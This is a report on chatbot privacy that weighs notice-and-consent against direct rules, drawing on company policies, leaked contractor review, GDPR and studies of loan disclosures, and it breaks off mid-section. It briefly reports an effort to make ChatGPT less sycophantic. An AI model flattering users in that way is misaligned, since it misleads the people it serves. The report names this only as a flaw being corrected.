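# Can notice and consent protect people who confide in AI assistants?

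## What people tell AI assistants and what companies do with it

AI assistants are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters and look things up, and many also talk to them about illnesses, marriages, debts and quarrels with employers. The companies store a chat log of what users submit and what the chatbot answers, and their privacy policies and help pages describe what they may do with it. In the United States, those documents largely determine how private a conversation is. Under this approach, called notice and consent, a company describes its data practices and treats the user's agreement, or continued use, as permission.

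ChatGPT alone had 700 million users in August 2025, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). By October 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, nearly half reported discussing their health with it and more than a third their personal finances. Of the respondents, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above email and social media posts. The sample was small, but a larger survey also suggests that people are willing to confide in chatbots. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, cites a 2024 Deloitte poll of nearly 4,000 US consumers, in which 62 per cent of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss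 personal medical topics with a chatbot.

### How a chat differs from a search query

People were typing their worries into search engines long before chatbots existed. Both products send the user's words to a company's servers, and the company may keep them, use them to improve its services and use them for advertising. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, acknowledges these similarities but argues that people disclose more to chatbots. Someone who would type "symptoms headache nausea" into a search engine might tell a chatbot that they are terrified, that the headaches have lasted three weeks, that they have not told their wife because her mother is ill, and that they cannot afford a specialist until next month.

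That message contains a medical fear, a family situation and a money problem, all linked. A reader might also infer things the writer didn't say, for instance that they have poor health insurance. Chatbots encourage people to confide in this way because they reply in a sympathetic tone and remember earlier exchanges, whereas a search engine returns links and the user leaves.

Christakis says chat logs differ in kind from search histories, which may be too strong. Years of searches under one account can also reveal an illness or a failing marriage, and the products are merging, since ChatGPT now includes search and Google's search pages include Gemini. Still, someone has to piece the story together from a search history, while a chat log already contains it, along with the person's reasons and the other people involved.

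### What the companies allow themselves

Most of what outsiders know about how companies handle chats comes from the companies' own documents. King and colleagues, at Stanford, coded the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. By some estimates, those six companies have nearly 90 per cent of the US chatbot market. Their rules were scattered across documents, with OpenAI relying on at least six policies. In February 2026, Christakis compared the policies, settings screens and help pages of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek. Neither project audited what happens on the servers, so the findings describe what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

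Suppose the person with the headaches sends that message to ChatGPT from a free account. OpenAI stores it, along with technical details such as the type of device and the general area it connects from. If the memory feature is on, ChatGPT may also save facts from the conversation, and can then bring up the headaches or the mother-in-law's diagnosis weeks later in a chat about something else.

AI companies also scan conversations for misuse. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows it to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and abuse. According to Christakis, Anthropic runs classifiers (models that sort text into categories) on conversations in real time and condenses individual chats into account-level summaries to spot patterns of abuse. This scanning applies even to users who refuse to let a company train on their chats, and Anthropic may still use their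 flagged conversations to improve its safety models.

### Human review

Human review means a company's staff or contractors read conversations, for safety or to improve the product. All five companies in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to do it. OpenAI lists four reasons on its help page: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models, which is the only one users can opt out of.

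A leak in September 2026 showed how the fourth reason works in practice. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from internal documents and real prompts that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read users' chats, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which is in users' interest. The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

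OpenAI uses software to remove personal information from the prompts before contractors see them, but concedes that sensitive details can still get through. Removing names would do little to disguise the headache message, because it would still mention the illness, the wife and the shortage of money, and a reader who knew the family might well recognise them.

Other companies also use human review. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it does so to improve its models. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those on personalisation projects may access some of it under its published policies. Google is the most open about the practice. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". OpenAI's help page has a similar line near the bottom.

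Nobody outside the companies knows what share of chats human reviewers read, and Christakis points out that users typically cannot find out whether any of their own chats were selected. He gives this as one reason for a separate "Sealed Mode" for conversations about health. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that ChatGPT's users do not know that humans read their chats.

### Training

King and colleagues found that all six US developers appeared to train on chats by default, meaning they used stored conversations to adjust their AI models. Some offered no way to opt out, some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. Anthropic was the exception until September 2025, when it began training on chats from its consumer plans unless the user turns this off. Christakis found the same default at the other services he studied, although DeepSeek's documents were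 too vague to show how its setting works.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that the company trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI does not train on business customers' chats unless they opt in. The company can evidently run the service without training on everyone's chats, so the consumer default is a commercial choice.

How much an opt-out achieves depends on the company:

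- **ChatGPT.** Turning training off costs the user nothing, and the chat history stays. But if the user later clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Christakis found the same override at Grok.
- **Gemini.** One setting, Keep Activity, controls both saved history and training, so a user who wants to return to old conversations has to accept training on them. With the setting off, sending feedback still hands over up to the last 24 hours of chats. Google adds that no Gemini setting stops it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.
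- **Claude.** In February 2026 the training choice also set how long Anthropic could keep data in its back-end systems: 30 days for those who opted out, up to five years for the rest. Deleting a conversation overrode the longer period. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down leads Anthropic to store the whole conversation.

Christakis objects to the feedback rule because a person who has deliberately opted out can undo that choice for a conversation with one click, without realising it. He also cites King and colleagues' complaint that OpenAI's label for its opt-out switch, "Improve the model for everyone", appeals to users' guilt and doesn't explain how their data is actually used.

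The effect of training on any one person is hard to measure. Opting out covers new conversations but cannot remove old ones from a model that has already been trained on them. Models can also memorise text. Christakis cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. They could give the model the book's opening words, but a stranger looking for someone's chat usually wouldn't have any of its text to start from. There appear to be few documented cases of a mainstream chatbot repeating one user's private conversation to another. For now, a contractor is more likely to read the headache message than another user is to get it from the model.

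### Advertisements

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free plan and the paid Go plan. The ads appear below the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By late October, the company had extended ads to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

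The conversation determines which ad a person sees. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants across several turns of the chat, followed by an auction, after which the system places the winning ad. Christakis found personalisation on by default. When it is on, the system can also draw on past chats and stored memories, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. A user who turns it off still gets ads based on the current conversation. To avoid ads altogether, the user can pay for a higher plan or accept a lower message limit on the free one.

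OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so none should appear under the headache message. To apply that rule, its software has to recognise that the chat is about health. The rule also covers only where ads appear. OpenAI describes what the system takes from a person's other chats as "select signals" and gives little further detail.

Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, and OpenAI promises not to sell user data or show advertisers the chats. Christakis found some form of "no sale" promise at all five companies and considers them genuine. The promises don't cover how a company itself uses the data, so OpenAI can keep its promise and still earn money from what users tell ChatGPT. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes.

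### Vendors, deletion and legal demands

Several outside firms may also handle the headache message. OpenAI passes content to vendors that provide hosting, customer support, safety work and data annotation (labelling and rating text for training), and these vendors are obliged to keep it confidential. Christakis accepts that such sharing is often legitimate but criticises the companies for telling users so little about who receives the content.

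Copies of a conversation can remain after the user deletes it. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's and Google's 2026 pages and, for Claude, from Christakis's February survey.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Back-end copy: 30 days, or up to five years with training on |
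| After deletion by the user | Up to 30 days, longer for security or legal reasons | Reviewed chats stay up to three years | Up to 30 days, longer for flagged chats |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | Not in the user's history |
| Chat flagged for safety | No fixed period | No fixed period | Up to two years; the safety score up to seven |

Google cuts the link between a reviewed chat and the user's account, which partly protects the user's identity but also prevents the user from deleting the copy. Deletion at OpenAI likewise does not cover material the company has already de-identified and separated from the account.

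Courts and police can ask for any user data a company still holds. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose data when the law requires it, or when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. If it receives a lawful subpoena, the company may keep the data for as long as the legal obligation lasts, even after the user has deleted it. Christakis notes that these conversations have no protection like the professional secrecy that binds lawyers and doctors.

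### How notice came to count as permission

Notice and consent dates from the early days of computerised records. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a code of fair information practices. The code would have banned secret record systems, let people find out what a record held about them and correct it, and required record-keepers to guard against misuse. It would also have required a person's consent before their information was used for a new purpose. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies but not private companies.

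When commerce moved onto the web in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, worked from a list of principles headed by notice and choice. Websites posted privacy policies, and the commission could act against a company that broke its own policy. King and colleagues observe that this puts the burden on consumers, who have to investigate each company's practices and decide whether to use the service. Congress has still not passed a general consumer privacy law. Twenty states have their own, but even California's, the broadest, does not forbid companies from collecting personal data.

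Notice and choice left out much of the 1973 code. The person with the headaches wrote to get an answer. Training a model on the message and using it to choose an advertisement are both new purposes, and the code would have required consent for each. Under notice and choice, a passage in a policy and a setting the user never changed can be enough.

### Europe's six legal bases

Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and consent is one of six. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the company or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them.

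Google publishes the legal bases it relies on for Gemini. It relies on its contract with users to answer their questions, and on legitimate interests to train its models on typed chats and check those chats for abuse. It asks for consent only for certain features, such as Memory and the use of voice recordings to improve its services. A European who types the headache message into Gemini with Keep Activity on may therefore contribute to training without having consented, though they have a right to object. The GDPR requires a further ground for using health data, such as explicit consent, and Google's list has no separate entry for health data.

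Advertising gets different treatment: OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

A company that does not rely on consent must still give people notice. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which comments were passed to an outside firm. It held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. As Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, OpenAI had to tell European users about the contractors when it collected their chats, even if it removed usernames afterwards. When asked before publication where it had told them, OpenAI did not answer. After publication, it pointed to a help page.

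## The arguments for and against relying on consent

One argument for notice and consent is that people who confide in chatbots want different things. Someone with a long illness may want ChatGPT to remember every symptom since spring, while someone in a custody dispute may want no record at all. Some people would rather see advertisements, or let a company train on their chats, than pay for a subscription. If companies describe what they do and users decide, nobody has to choose one level of privacy for everyone.

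### Why regulators like notice

Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, collected the reasons regulators keep returning to notice. A rule on what companies may do with data has to set a limit somewhere, and people value privacy so differently that any limit can look arbitrary. Notice also requires fewer resources from regulators, because an agency can check that a company has described its practices and that the description is true, without having to study and judge every new business model. Companies also resist notice requirements less than they resist bans.

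Calo also worries that bans prevent useful work. His example was Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from people's Google searches, and which a ban on storing searches might have prevented. The example is weaker now, because Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 after greatly overestimating a flu season. Project Lily's attempt to make ChatGPT less sycophantic is a better example, since real conversations are an obvious place to look for flattery.

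Another argument for relying on consent is that it respects users as adults. Solove (2024) accepts this argument in *Murky Consent*, even though he calls most privacy consent a fiction. Some people gladly swap their data for discounts or free services, and he thinks they should keep some freedom to do so even when they choose badly. The person with the headaches, who cannot afford a specialist until next month, might know that a contractor could read the message and still want an answer tonight.

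This argument is less persuasive when the message is used for something that isn't needed to answer it, such as training. If training on messages were banned, the person might have to pay for the assistant, but outsiders cannot tell how much free access depends on training.

### A notice as an enforceable promise

A privacy notice can protect people who never read it, because the company has to follow it. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission has treated breaking a promise in a privacy notice as a deceptive trade practice. Solove thinks the notices would have meant little without this enforcement. Few users sued over broken promises, most of those cases faltered, and courts still disagree about whether a privacy notice is a contract.

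The commission's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, shows how enforcement works. BetterHelp's questionnaire asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. According to the commission's complaint, announced in March 2023, BetterHelp promised several times during sign-up to use and disclose this information only for limited purposes, such as providing counselling. It then passed email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo. It also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads.

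BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. Under the final order, issued in July 2023, it paid $7.8 million for refunds and may no longer share health data for advertising. It must also get affirmative consent before disclosing personal information to certain other companies for any purpose. Consent counts only if the person is asked separately about a specific practice and agrees through a clear action. Customers did not have to show that they had read the promises to get a refund.

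So a notice does have legal force, but the remedy was slow. The refunds went to people who had paid for the service between August 2017 and December 2020. Much of the complaint also depended on what BetterHelp had promised, so it would have been weaker against a company that promised less. Calo himself remarks that lawyers write privacy policies to be as permissive as possible. It would be hard to catch OpenAI breaking its word about the "select signals" its advertising system takes from other chats, because the phrase commits it to so little.

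The commission accused BetterHelp of unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, partly for sharing health data without affirmative consent. A more honest privacy policy might not have defeated the unfairness charge. But a ban on unfair conduct applies whatever the notice contains, so that part of the case supports direct rules on companies at least as much as it supports notice.

### Readers other than the user

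Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, agrees with the critics that clicking "I agree" proves very little, but he wants to keep the notices. Informed consent requires deep understanding, because the person usually gives up rights and takes on responsibility for what follows. People need to know much less to spot a problem, hold back a detail or ask an expert for help. Privacy organisations employ lawyers and technologists who can understand notices that ordinary users cannot, and without compulsory notices these organisations would have few ways to find out what private firms do.

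The evidence from chatbots partly supports his view. Christakis, like King and colleagues, could compare the companies' practices because the companies had published their policies. Journalists and rivals can use the same policies to embarrass a company or offer something better. However, the public learned about Project Lily's hundreds of contractors from a leak. OpenAI's help page mentioned human review, but an accurate notice can still leave out details that would make a reader stop and think.

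Writing a privacy notice can also lead a company to change how it handles data. Susser cites research by law professor Peter Swire on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which requires American financial firms to send their customers privacy notices. To draft them, many firms had to trace how data moved between their departments and outside partners, often for the first time. Swire found that many discovered practices they then decided to change. Customers benefited even if they threw the notice away, although the evidence comes from a single, heavily regulated industry.

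Most of these benefits come from notice alone. A law could require companies to publish their data practices without treating a user's silence as permission for them. Susser takes roughly this position. He wants legal limits on harmful practices first, with notices informing people about whatever remains lawful. He also acknowledges that keeping notices is risky, because some users take the existence of a privacy policy as a sign that the company protects their privacy.

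### Better notices

Calo proposes what he calls visceral notice, in which people learn what a product does from the experience of using it. He doesn't defend the privacy policy as it stands, and he concedes that tables, icons and labels improve understanding only slightly. He and a colleague once tried to test whether a short policy worked better than a long one, but had to give up because nobody clicked on either.

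He describes three ways of doing this. One is to use something familiar, such as the shutter sound a phone camera makes so that bystanders know somebody is taking a picture. Another uses common psychological reactions. In an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, people answered personal questions more honestly when the survey had bright colours, a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD R U???" than when it looked official. Calo suggests that a sober design could put people on their guard wherever a website collects sensitive information. A chatbot's warm, informal replies presumably make people less guarded.

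The remaining technique is to show people their own data. When the software company Mozilla tested features for its browser, it let users see a report of what it had collected and asked for their approval before the report left their computer. A chatbot could similarly show the user the headache message as a contractor would see it, with the summary of their memories above, before the message went into a pool for human review.

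Solove (2013) doubts that graphic warnings would work for privacy. They may succeed on cigarette packets because cancer and death are concrete, whereas the consequences of giving away data are abstract. That seems right when data is used to train models or target advertisements, but it is less convincing for human review, since most people can easily imagine a stranger reading about their marriage.

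Calo argues only that critics have tested written notices and found them inadequate, and that it is premature to give up on notice altogether before anyone has tested the other kinds.

### What has to go right

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, think the problem goes beyond bad drafting. Mandated disclosure laws require one party to give the other information before a decision, such as a loan's interest rate or a treatment's risks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and reviewed research on whether disclosure works in fields including lending and medicine. They concluded that it regularly fails because it depends on a long series of steps that are unlikely to succeed. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it properly, and recipients have to notice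 it, read it, understand it and use it.

Failures at each step compound quickly. If 70 per cent of people notice a disclosure, 70 per cent of those read it, 70 per cent of the readers understand it, and 70 per cent of those who understand it act on it, only about 24 per cent of people complete all four steps. These rates are invented, and they are far too high for a privacy policy.

The person with the headaches opened ChatGPT because they were frightened about their health. To keep their chats out of training, they would have to notice that ChatGPT trains on chats by default, find the right page among OpenAI's several policies, and work out that a later thumbs-down can let OpenAI train on the whole conversation even if they have opted out. Then they would have to change the setting and remember not to rate the answers.

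Defenders of consent can reply that not everybody has to read the terms. If enough careful customers leave companies with bad terms, those companies have a reason to improve the terms for everyone. But this requires a fair number of careful customers, and Solove cites a study in which people opened the standard terms less than 1 per cent of the time. Those customers also need a company with better terms to switch to, and the large American developers all appear to have the same default on training.

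Bubb (2015) offers a better reply in *TMI?*, a review of a later book by Ben-Shahar and Schneider. He uses the psychological distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic judgement. He argues that their criticism holds for disclosures meant to prepare people for a careful decision, because most people dislike such decisions and avoid the effort. Other disclosures are meant to influence a quick judgement, and they require much less of the reader. He rejects a general presumption against disclosure and wants researchers to test which disclosures work.

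Bubb is right that the failure of past notices doesn't prove that every future notice will fail. But his answer supports warnings more than it supports consent. If a message on the screen makes someone uneasy and they leave out their wife's name, the warning has protected the wife a little, but OpenAI still doesn't have the person's informed permission to train on the rest. A notice that works by provoking a quick reaction may change what people do without giving them the understanding that consent is supposed to be based on.

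### Too many notices

Even an excellent notice must share people's attention with all the others. In their essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, for The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload, when one disclosure contains too much, from accumulation, when people meet too many disclosures in a day, however short each is. American regulators designed a clear mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but a real borrower receives it in a stack of at least 50 forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker adds one more notice and none is responsible for the overall burden.

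Privacy has the same difficulty. Susser cites a 2008 estimate that an average person would need 244 hours a year just to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. A single chatbot can have separate settings for training, memory and personalised ads, plus the special rule about feedback, and many people use more than one.

A defender of consent might answer that people can ration their attention. A service they tell about their illness, debts and marriage deserves more of it than a household appliance does, and lawmakers could reserve prominent warnings for the few practices that matter most. This reply is sensible for a single company's product, because a regulator could limit how many requests that company makes. But that limit wouldn't reduce the notices people receive from everyone else, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that no agency has the authority to reduce the total.

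Requiring separate consent for each practice increases the number of requests people face. The GDPR rejects silence as consent and requires a company that relies on consent to ask for it separately for each type of processing. Solove considers this better than the American approach, but he objects that so many organisations ask so often that people tire and give each request less thought.

### When reading would not help

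Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that people couldn't manage their privacy even if they read every page, understood it all and had time to think. A perfect notice would solve the problems described so far, but the person with the headaches would still have too many organisations to deal with one by one. Many harms also arise when somebody combines information that different organisations have collected over time.

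When people send a message to an AI assistant, they can't weigh what it will reveal alongside questions they haven't yet thought of asking. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about headaches in March. In June they ask whether their bank would let them pause mortgage payments, and in September they ask for help with a letter requesting shorter hours. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest a serious illness and a falling income, which would interest a lender or an insurer.

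The company's plans also change. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that companies cannot give notice in advance when the value of data lies in uses nobody has anticipated. For example, people who confided in ChatGPT in 2024 did so before it carried advertisements, and those old chats may now help determine which advertisements they see.

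They also describe a "transparency paradox", in which an accurate account of how data moves between companies would confuse even sophisticated users, while an account simple enough to follow leaves out the details that matter. Better design can make a notice easier to see, but it cannot supply facts that do not exist yet or simplify a complicated system.

The obvious objection is that people validly consent to marriages and operations without knowing how they will turn out. Barocas and Nissenbaum respond that before a patient sees a consent form for an unusual or especially risky treatment, doctors must already have persuaded expert colleagues that its likely value justifies its risks. The patient then decides only whether to accept a treatment that others have judged acceptable. In privacy, consent has usually had to establish both that a practice is acceptable and that the person wants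 it.

A defender could also revive the 1973 code's rule that a new purpose needs new consent. That would have helped the person who confided in ChatGPT before it had ads, but it would also mean more requests, which worsens the problem of accumulation. The rule would not help much in the example of the headaches, the mortgage and the shorter hours, because the revealing part is their combination, and no single request would bring that to the person's attention.

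The two complaints about consent therefore need different answers. A prominent line in the chat window might reach people who would never open a policy. For human review, that line could be enough to give them a real choice, because "our contractors may read this" is short, true and easy to understand. No wording could give them a real choice about inferences drawn years later from many conversations.

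### What other people's choices give away

Barocas and Nissenbaum also argue that what a few people disclose can expose others who refuse to share anything, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". The American retailer Target wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Some had told it by joining its baby shower registry, so its analysts studied what those women bought and searched for the same pattern in other customers' purchases. Target could then identify women as likely to be pregnant even if they had told it nothing.

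Refusing to share data protects a person less when the volunteers who do share it closely resemble the whole population, because their data can be used to infer things about those who refused. BetterHelp used the same idea commercially when it gave Facebook details of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people, who had not told BetterHelp anything.

A chatbot company could work in the same way. If many users discuss a diagnosis openly, the company might learn which questions people tend to ask before a diagnosis, and then recognise the pattern in a user who has never mentioned being ill. Opting out of training would keep that user's chats out of the sample, but it would not stop the company from applying the pattern to them.

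Still, a guess based on other people's data misses many personal details. Target could estimate that a woman was pregnant without knowing whether she was happy about it or whom she had told. Patterns in other people's chats would not reveal that a particular person has hidden three weeks of headaches from their wife. Withholding consent therefore still gives some protection when a conversation contains such details, as confidences usually do. Barocas and Nissenbaum's argument is strongest against the claim that consent protects people from being sorted into categories. Advertisers and lenders often need only a category, such as "probably ill" or "probably short of money".

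### Consent that permits less

If consent is this weak, the simplest remedy is to stop relying on it, but the critics disagree about what should follow. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think a disclosure that doesn't work doesn't necessarily need a replacement, and that lawmakers should decide which problems are serious enough to need another solution. Barocas and Nissenbaum want society to decide which choices companies may ask people to make at all. In a 2013 article, Solove described what he named the consent dilemma, in which consent to data uses is often meaningless, but having the state choose for everyone takes away even more of their freedom.

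Solove's *Murky Consent* starts from the philosopher Heidi Hurd's idea that consent works a kind of moral magic and "turns a trespass into a dinner party". The law gives a click or a failure to opt out that power, although the person may not have known there was anything to decide. Solove proposes that the law keep accepting such consent while recognising that it is mostly fictional. The consent would give the company only a narrow licence to use the data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid at any time.

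Companies relying on this weaker consent would have to obtain it appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, avoid creating unreasonable risks, and observe a duty of loyalty, which means not using a person's data or trust against that person's interests. OpenAI could presumably still use the headache message to write a reply and, if the person wanted, to remember the symptoms. Using it to choose ads would be harder to defend, because someone asking about a frightening symptom doesn't expect that.

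Consent would still let people choose differently within the limits set by the duties, so that one user could keep the memory feature on and another could turn it off. A sceptic could fairly say, though, that the duties provide all the protection and consent adds little. The duties would make regulators' work harder. Regulators like notice because checking a description is easier than judging a practice, but Solove would have them decide what is loyal, reasonable or too risky. Companies would have to guess those decisions in advance.

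### The relative in the conversation

The headache message also mentions the wife's mother. If the person added that the mother has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, the message would also disclose a grave risk to the wife, because each child of an affected parent has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, Solove (2023) makes the general point that genetic data always reveals something about the rest of the family. Neither woman has typed anything into ChatGPT, and both may be among the people least willing to have a contractor read about the illness.

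A better notice could help the two women somewhat. If a line on the screen reminded the user that staff may read the chat, they might write "a relative" and leave out the diagnosis. But they may have good reason to include it, because they want advice on whether to burden their wife with another worry, and the advice will be better if it takes into account how serious the first one is. The user benefits from the detail, while the two women bear most of the risk. Reading the policy carefully wouldn't change this, because users can consent only for themselves.

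The company also cannot easily ask the mother-in-law for consent. It would have to find out who she is, which means collecting more information about her, and she would learn from the request that a member of her family had been discussing her illness with a chatbot. The GDPR requires companies to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception probably covers most relatives mentioned in chat logs.

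Defenders of consent can fairly answer that people have always talked about their families. People don't usually ask a mother-in-law's permission before describing her illness to a friend, and if she could veto the conversation, they could hardly describe their own lives. That is a good reason to let people tell a chatbot about their relatives, but not to let the company train on what they said or have a contractor read it.

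Doctors, too, write down a patient's family history without asking the family. The doctor's duty to keep the information confidential protects the relatives, whether or not they know about the conversation. The patient's signature would not protect them, and they never sign anything themselves.

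## What loan disclosures have achieved

Lending is a favourable test for disclosure because a loan has a price that the lender knows, and researchers can check whether people who saw it borrowed less or paid less. If disclosures do little for borrowers, they are unlikely to do much for people who confide in chatbots, because the risks of confiding are far harder to state.

### The price of a loan

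The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 makes American lenders disclose their interest rates and fees. The most important of these disclosures, according to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, is the annual percentage rate (APR), a uniform measure of what credit costs. Congress hoped that if borrowers could compare prices, they would use credit more wisely and lenders would have to compete harder for their business.

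A payday loan, which falls due on the borrower's next payday, shows how the APR works. Suppose someone borrows $300 for 14 days and the lender charges $15 for every $100, or $45 in all. The fee is 15 per cent of the loan, and a year contains about 26 periods of 14 days:

$45 ÷ $300 × (365 ÷ 14) = 3.91, or an APR of 391 per cent

The borrower can now see that this loan is much more expensive than a credit card at 16 per cent. But the APR doesn't show how much the borrower will pay, because it is 391 per cent whether they repay on time or keep renewing. Someone who repays on time pays one $45 fee. Someone who renews the loan every two weeks for three months pays six fees, or $270, and still owes the original $300.

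Many payday borrowers don't know the APR on a typical payday loan or what borrowing for several months would cost. In a phone survey of 185 borrowers for *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009), about half said they did not know the APR, although lenders have to disclose it. About 40 per cent of those who gave an answer knew it was very high, but another large group gave a number close to the fee, such as 17 per cent. Most of those who estimated the cost of borrowing $300 for three months gave the cost for a single pay period.

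### Better forms

A clearer form can correct some of this confusion. *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2007) reports a test of one by two economists at the Federal Trade Commission. They gave 819 recent mortgage customers the paperwork for two hypothetical loans and asked questions about the costs. Half the customers received the existing forms, and half a three-page prototype with all the key costs on its first page. Customers answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly with the existing forms and 80 per cent with the prototype.

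Some of the gains were much larger. Among customers using the existing forms, 74 per cent failed to notice that a loan included charges for optional insurance, compared with 30 per cent of those using the prototype. Customers with good credit did only slightly better on the existing forms than those with poor credit, which suggests that the problem lay more with the forms than with the readers.

Even with the prototype, nearly a quarter of customers could not say which loan was cheaper. Three in ten did not notice a large lump sum due at the end of the loan, the same share as with the old forms. A researcher also directed their attention to the costs during the test. The experiment shows that a good form can help people who study it, but it did not measure whether anyone would get a cheaper mortgage.

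Even an accurate disclosure can lead people to make worse choices. The US housing department had proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what a lender pays them for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate. According to Inman's *HUD's mortgage reform will increase loan costs* (2004), a lender dealing directly with borrowers could earn the same money from the higher rate without having to disclose it. In *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo tested the proposed disclosure on more than 500 recent mortgage customers. It confused them and led a significant proportion to choose the more expensive loan. It also made them less likely to choose a broker's loan that cost no more than a direct lender's.

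Chatbot companies could create the same problem. Because Google is the most open about human review, a user might conclude that only Google has people reading chats, and send the message about the headaches to a company that does the same but discloses it less prominently. A useful disclosure rule would have to require every company to put the warning in the same place.

### Messages to people already in debt

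Forms that work in a test may do much less when they arrive by post. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) describes a trial with a large Mexican bank and 167,190 of its riskier credit card accounts. The average interest rate was 44 per cent a year. In a survey before the trial, only 3 per cent of cardholders said they knew their exact rate, although 92 per cent said they read their statements carefully.

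In February 2011 the bank sent about 77,000 of these customers one of seven messages, chosen at random, and sent the rest nothing. One message gave the customer's own interest rate in very large type. Its estimated effect on average debt was 35 pesos, about 0.2 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The message had no effect on late payment or account closures.

Another message gave the number of months customers would need to clear their debt by making minimum payments. Customers had guessed 13 months on average, when the true figure was 27. The message did not reduce their debt, and among those who owed the most or regularly paid interest, it slightly increased late payment. Seira and colleagues suggest that some people found the number so discouraging that they stopped paying.

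Warnings and comparisons did somewhat better. Some customers saw a picture of a thermometer showing that their risk of default was high compared with similar people, and this cut late payment by about 8 per cent. A warning that people tend to overestimate how fast they will pay off debt reduced what customers owed by about 0.7 per cent. Both effects faded within a month or two. The bank also insisted on showing lower-risk customers a congratulatory thermometer, and they then paid late more often.

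Later trials at two other Mexican banks gave groups of about 30,000 customers a table of rival banks' prices, either once or every month for seven months. Neither version had a detectable effect on debt or late payment, even though the table let customers compare rates and the monthly repetition made the information harder to forget.

The messages cost only 2.5 pesos each, so even a small improvement could justify sending them. The thermometer warning raised the bank's profit by 285 pesos per customer. But the purpose of Truth in Lending was to make credit markets more competitive and borrowing better informed, and the Mexican results provide no evidence that letters like these would do so.

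### A disclosure and fee limits in one law

The American Credit CARD Act of 2009 both required cost disclosures and limited costs, so the two approaches can be compared. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) examined the law's effects using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. It compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover, before and after the rules took effect.

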